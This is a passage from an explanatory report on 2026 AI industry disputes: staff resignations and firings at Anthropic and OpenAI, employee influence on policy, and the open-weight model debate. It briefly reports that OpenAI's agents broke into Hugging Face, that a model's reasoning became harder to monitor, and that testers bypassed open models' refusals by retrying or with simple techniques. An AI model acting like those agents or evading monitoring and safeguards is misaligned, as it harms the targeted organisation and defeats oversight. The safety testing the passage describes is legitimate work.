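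On August 4, Congressman Josh Gottheimer used the letter to support his call for mandatory rules on AI, according to his office's *STATEMENT* (2026). The letter's signers had asked for something narrower than he did.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a series of posts, he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by racing to build AI that could improve itself. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He also urged other staff to reconsider their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

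Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told the outlet that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. His loss is good evidence that he was sincere in warning of catastrophe, though it does not make his forecast more likely to be right. The evidence matters because critics of AI companies often suspect that such warnings are advertising, since they make the product sound powerful.

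Coxon's first post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Anthropic researchers had resigned publicly before, with much less effect. Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's Safeguards Research Team, had posted a resignation letter with four footnotes and a poem, according to PC Gamer. Coxon's accusation was easier to understand, and it came soon after the Hugging Face break-in became public.

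More unusually, several of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic endorsed his concerns while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him, according to Fortune (2026). The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) reports that the company's alignment lead admitted it had no clear solution for making such powerful AI share human values. Coxon is hard to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee because people responsible for working on the problem agree with much of his diagnosis.

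Employees who object to a company's decision may disagree about whether to stay or resign. A safety researcher who stays can still test models and argue with managers, while one who leaves can speak more freely but soon loses track of what the company is doing. If the most worried people all resign, fewer people inside the company will oppose the next decision.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

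All three had worked closely with people outside the company. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Korbak had separately studied why it had become harder to monitor models like Astra by reading their reasoning. Wang had helped lead the programme for setting out the evidence that a model is safe.

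Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two of its advisory groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied wrongdoing and gave an account of each case. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Wang also described in social media posts what OpenAI had told them.

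| | The accusation, according to the researchers | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, asked the IT department to end the access, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes |
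| Balesni | They describe no specific charge, but defend his contacts with outsiders | He was working on limits across several companies, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason for dismissing him in a meeting but never in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

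The three also denied being the source of The Information's report about Astra's design, and said the report had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had heard allegations about a shared memo for the board, but said OpenAI had never raised the subject with them.

OpenAI replied within hours. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It denied dismissing them for raising concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that reason. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. It also praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas.

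The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Korbak could have followed the company's customs and still broken a written rule. The letter is consistent with this, since it says that he "made every effort" to comply and that the policies were changing at the time. But if OpenAI was still writing its rules for working with METR, it has not offered enough support for describing them as clear.

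OpenAI's general denial is also partly believable. Many of its employees, including its chief scientist, had warned publicly about the dangers of AI and kept their jobs, so the company probably doesn't dismiss people merely for expressing concern. It could still have had a narrower motive, such as anger that staff had told outsiders too much about an embarrassing incident. The company could see that as a legitimate worry about secrets, while the researchers could see it as punishment for helping an investigator do a thorough job.

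OpenAI has not named the documents or the rules involved, and it is not publicly known whether METR received anything it should not have. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company's statement gave no more specific reason. Employers often keep such details private, partly to protect the people they dismiss, but that reason is weaker here because the three have already discussed the accusations in public. Wang's account would be fairly easy to check, since OpenAI should have a record of when she asked IT to remove her access and when she reported the message.

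Even a justified dismissal can frighten other staff if nobody explains it. An engineer who sends test results to METR cannot tell from OpenAI's statement which part of Korbak's conduct to avoid, so the safest response is to tell outsiders less. The three asked OpenAI to write clear rules for working with evaluators. Such rules would help whichever account is true.

They also feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to end or restrict METR's work. In September, Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On October 9, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. How useful the contracts are will depend on whether the assessors can speak freely with the people who run the tests.

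### Whether dissent changed decisions

The strongest evidence that employees have influence comes from OpenAI's politics in 2026. The company supported an Illinois bill requiring more transparency and, at the last minute, a California bill requiring independent audits. Greg Brockman's planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a pro-AI political group, was cancelled. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers.

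People tend to overestimate their own influence. OpenAI attributed its positions to the progress of its technology, and events support that explanation. Its agents had broken into another company in July, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some development as a result. An executive who opposed audits in the spring could have changed their mind by August without any pressure from staff.

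But executives learn what the technology is doing largely from researchers. When Pachocki concluded that no company could safely continue at full speed for much longer, he was both interpreting technical evidence and putting pressure on his employer. The break-in probably changed some researchers' minds too, so it may have increased pressure from staff as well as persuading executives directly.

The companies also had a political reason to change. Sources close to them told Curi that executives now see some regulation as inevitable and want to shape it. A company with that aim might support a moderate bill even if all its employees were indifferent.

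The donation is the clearest sign of staff influence, because Brockman withheld the money after staff had objected to that group. A better understanding of AI explains the decision less directly, though it might have changed his view of the group's politics. For the state bills, the evidence does not show which explanation is right.

Employees have had less visible success in stopping products. OpenAI released Astra despite internal worries about monitoring it, and its managers overruled staff who wanted to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The company dropped erotica in ChatGPT after staff objected, but investors had objected too. One likely reason for the difference is that a company gives up much less by supporting a state bill than by delaying its best model.

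### Whether researchers should have a veto

A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. Still, some policymakers were frustrated that AI companies opposed a proposal at one point and supported it at another. A government cannot easily negotiate with a chief executive whose staff may reject the agreement.

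A more basic objection is that nobody elected these researchers, most of them are well paid, and they share a professional culture that may exaggerate some dangers and overlook others. Other people bear most of the harm when a useful product arrives late. If a few dozen employees can stop a release by threatening to quit, patients who might have benefited from it have no way to appeal.

The objection that nobody elected the researchers also applies to the executives, who have more money at stake. Removing the researchers' influence would leave the decision to an even smaller group. The objection is much stronger against a right to block releases than against a right to speak or resign, since a company can ignore a warning and people are entitled to stop working for an employer they distrust.

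Threats to resign also do not always favour caution. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used one to bring back Altman after the directors dismissed him. Anyone who supports employees' power because it might delay a dangerous model has to accept that it can also defeat the people meant to supervise the company.

Many of the researchers do not want the final say. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that democratic processes, not individual companies, should set the pace of AI development. He added that voters and lawmakers first need to know what is happening inside the companies, including how the companies train and use their unreleased models. Voters and lawmakers now learn much of this from employees who take a personal risk to tell them.

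## The public debate over open and closed models

In July 2026 AI companies took the argument about open weights to Washington. Employees usually disagree about whether to release a particular model, but the companies now had to say whether governments should restrict open release in general. On July 24, 25 companies and organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Anthropic declined to sign.

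### The letter of July 24

Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted the letter. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese model had approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration had considered sanctions against Chinese labs. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, adds that companies feared a crackdown after the break-in at Hugging Face, even though OpenAI's own agents, not an open model, had carried it out.

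Microsoft and the other signers asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They admitted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength. They also wanted protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits ordinary products better than open weights, because a company cannot recall published weights once they cause harm.

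The first signers included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. By August 2 there were 235 signers (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

### Anthropic's position

Amodei published his answer on July 27. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*, describes it as a response to critics who had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither of his main fears.

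His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. This danger would exist whether or not that government published the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open models may make such attacks more likely, but the attackers would probably not be legitimate American companies.

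Amodei wanted the US government to keep powerful chips out of China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with the signers that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He rejected their claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence against it would take years.

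Even if all models had to pass the same tests, open models would probably fail more often, because testers have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. If the most capable open models cannot pass, mandatory testing would keep them off the market much as a ban would, except that a developer could get its model approved by showing that it was safe. Amodei also acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, so it would need China's cooperation.

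Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that in June, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, the company had made the same argument as the letter's signers. Its two positions are compatible, since a company can support required tests and still object to a sudden order issued without a published technical case.

### The case for open weights

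The simplest argument for open models is that their users don't have to depend on the developer. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to the developer, and nobody else can change or withdraw the hospital's copy. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks after the government's order, but a similar order could not have disabled copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

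Researchers need model weights for some kinds of safety work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that the institute's Model Transparency team depends on them for part of its research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

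Open weights also encourage competition, because a start-up can adapt an existing model without paying to train one. Supporters extend this argument to competition between countries, saying that if American companies stop publishing models, businesses at home and abroad will build on Chinese ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in them.

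Artzi adds a less familiar argument, that having many different models may prevent the world from settling into a single way of thinking. But Artzi also questions the comparison with open-source software that the letter's signers relied on. Open-source software grew largely from donated labour, while training a large model requires buying hardware and electricity. Another weakness of the comparison is that users have a reason to install a new version of open-source software when it fixes a flaw, but criminals have no reason to replace an old model that helps them commit crimes.

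### The case for withholding the strongest models

Opponents of publishing the most capable models argue mainly that a mistake is hard to correct, and recent open models have had weak safeguards from the start. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused to help with hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by trying again a few times. Low prices help attackers as well as honest users. A long simulated attack cost about $85 in fees with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with the open GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

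GLM-5.3, a later model from the Chinese company Z.ai, made the concern more concrete. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in most simulated tests but failed against Claude models that had safeguards. Anthropic sells a competing product and benefits from this comparison, but the US government's testing centre had separately called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

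Anthropic had given vetted organisations a head start of about five months with Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But users also have to install the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October study in which GLM-5.3 worked out attacks from published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users. Attackers with a model like that can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs.

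Both sides cite the break-in at Hugging Face. Nvidia used it to promote the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition for open defensive tools, because a closed model had refused to help Hugging Face respond. Vetted access to a hosted model could solve the same problem without helping attackers, but only for organisations approved before an emergency.

Whether a model should be published depends largely on how quickly defenders can respond. A software company may fix a flaw within days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Someone can therefore reasonably support publishing a model that is good at hacking but oppose publishing one that is equally good at designing viruses.

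### How far open models are behind

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index of general ability to measure the gap between open and closed models on December 3. The method finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

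| What the researchers compared | Date in 2026 | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | December | 177 days |
| Hacking ability, measured by Epoch AI | October | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking ability, measured by AISI | July | 4 to 7 months |

The gap shrinks when someone publishes a better open model and otherwise grows by a day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger unreleased models, so open models are probably further behind the best that exist.

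The overall gap between open and closed models has not narrowed steadily. Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. AISI's measurements since 2025 show a clearer narrowing for hacking.

A shorter gap between closed and open models has opposite effects on two decisions. Suppose software companies need five months to fix the flaws that a new closed model can find. If open models are seven months behind, the companies finish two months before attackers can download an equally capable model. If open models are three months behind, attackers can download one two months before the companies finish.

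With the shorter gap, withholding the closed model provides only three months of protection, which makes the lost sales and the lost benefits to users harder to justify. But publishing the open model becomes more dangerous, because attackers get it while many of the flaws are still there, and nobody can take it back. When the gap is long, an open release mostly spreads abilities that people have had time to prepare for.

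These higher stakes apply mainly to whoever publishes the best open model. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so by the marginal-risk test its release probably added little to what attackers could already do. Moonshot's decision mattered more, and so did its incomplete attempt to remove hacking skills.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation helps explain how a developer with less computing power can stay close to the leaders. A company might send a million difficult questions to a stronger model, collect the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. Learning from these worked examples takes much less computing power than discovering good methods by trial and error, because the stronger model's developer has already paid for most of the experiments.

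Companies routinely distill their own models, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, regards Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. The letter's signers called distillation a widely used technique and wanted narrow rules against unlawful copying. Amodei agreed that the rules should be narrow, but argued that large-scale distillation lets Chinese companies partly evade limits on chips. He thought it could bring them within a few months of the American leaders but not past them.

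Moonshot denies having relied on distillation. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business for corporate customers, said that Kimi K3's improvement came mainly from original design, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was far behind American models at exploiting software flaws. That gap is weak evidence, since a company that concentrated on other skills would get a similar result. Artzi noted that some people doubted the accusations because of the timing and the limits of distillation, while others had found evidence to support them.

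Outsiders struggle to settle accusations of distillation because the accuser holds the best evidence, its own records of what customers asked. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on models that companies had developed independently.

The threat of distillation gives companies a commercial reason to monitor users. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how, in October, Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to copy Claude and stopped users from editing parts of their conversation history, a method of extracting the model's reasoning. The threat also gives companies a reason to withhold a model completely. Competitors cannot distil a model they cannot query, so an unreleased model may keep its lead longer than the usual gap suggests.

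### What companies said in public and in private

For several companies, the public record can be set beside emails, leaks or interviews with staff.

| Company | Public position | Evidence from inside |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015–16 | Its technology would be "available to everyone" | Sutskever wrote that the company should share less as AI became more powerful, and Musk agreed |
| OpenAI, 2022–26 | It signed a letter praising the competition that open weights create | Altman had written in 2022 that an open release would make it harder for new competitors to raise money |
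| Meta, 2025 | Its position on open source was "unchanged" | Senior staff had discussed replacing their open flagship with a closed one |
| Google, 2025–26 | It signed the same letter, which also praised openness for improving safety | Researchers described new limits on publishing papers |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It opposed a ban and wanted tests for open and closed models | Amodei's leaked message to staff concerned the Pentagon, not open weights |

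OpenAI in 2016 is the clearest case of a mismatch between a company's public statements and its private plans. Within weeks of promising openness, its leaders were discussing plans in emails to become less open. By 2023, Sutskever was publicly making the same argument for less openness that they had made in those emails.

Altman's 2022 email and the 2026 letter differ on how free models affect competition, but both descriptions can be true, because a free model helps companies that build products on it and hurts companies that want to sell a similar model. The letter's signers mentioned only the helpful effect. Altman may also have changed his mind in the four years between the two documents.

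OpenAI's public position shifted quickly in the days around the letter. On July 22, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open models. The next day, Greg Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban on Chinese ones, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI signed the letter within days. Its spokesperson had already said that progress by Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness", so signing was more a change of emphasis than a reversal.

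Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government for something different from what their employers had requested in the letter on open weights. OpenAI also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. Someone can consistently want open access to today's models and a way to slow the development of later ones, but the two aims would conflict if a government had to restrict open developers to enforce a slowdown.

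Artzi is a rarer case because he publicly criticised a campaign that his employer, Google, had joined. He wrote that self-interest had taken over the debate on all sides and that the cynicism was sometimes "too naked to bear". But he did not discuss Google, so his essay does not show what he thought of its decision to sign.

### Whether business models predict positions

If financial interest explains the debate, companies that sell access to closed models should oppose open weights, and companies that profit when many people run models should support them. Nvidia fits this pattern. 吕 reports that it planned to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, which would increase demand for its chips. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models, and start-up investors, who want their firms to have cheap models to build on, also have a financial interest in open weights.

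On July 25 吕 said OpenAI had stayed off the letter to protect its income from closed models before selling shares to the public. OpenAI signed that weekend without changing how it made money, which does not fit that explanation. Google also signed although it sells access to closed models, and Microsoft helped lead the campaign despite being OpenAI's largest shareholder. 吕 calls Microsoft's signature a hedge against dependence on one supplier. That may be right, but commercial interest could have explained a refusal equally well, so it does not help much in predicting which companies will sign.

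Anthropic's refusal to sign fits its business interests, but it also opposed a ban that would have protected it from cheap competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspects a subtler motive and warns of regulatory capture, in which safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Anthropic's support for strict rules is consistent with that suspicion, but OpenAI could expect similar protection from such rules and has wanted weaker ones. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

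A company's business model is a better guide to its expensive decisions than the letters it signs. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing the letter, which did not require them to publish a model. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba have all kept their strongest models on their own servers, whatever they have said about openness. Nvidia's enthusiasm for open models is worth taking seriously because the company is spending billions of dollars on them, though it also expects to profit from them.

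### How rules affect the decision to publish

The EU's AI Act gives open models a limited exemption. A developer that publishes a model's weights, design and instructions under a free licence does not have to prepare the usual technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, and the law presumes that a model does if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of chip time. If each chip performed about 400 trillion calculations a second, that came to roughly 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, or 30% of the threshold. Above the threshold, a developer has to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not it publishes the weights.

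The United States has no general ban on open-weight models. By mid-October it had not put Chinese developers of such models on its trade blacklist over distillation or adopted a comprehensive policy on the practice, according to Zhou. ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) that the government restricted remote access to advanced American chips in November. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that such controls can still work if the government applies them at the right points. One such point is chips, which a company needs before it has a model to publish.

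Officials were also considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. If the government adopted it, some companies would probably look for an American alternative, which would give Meta and Amazon another reason to publish weights. Companies that switched might have to accept a weaker model, since Ergo was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

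The order against Fable 5 showed that the government can act against a hosted model after its release. It has much less power over an open model, so rules that rely on shutting models down will mainly affect hosted ones, which developers can still correct. Mandatory testing before release would apply to both. It would also give safety staff more influence inside companies, because executives can overrule their advice but could not legally ignore a failed test.
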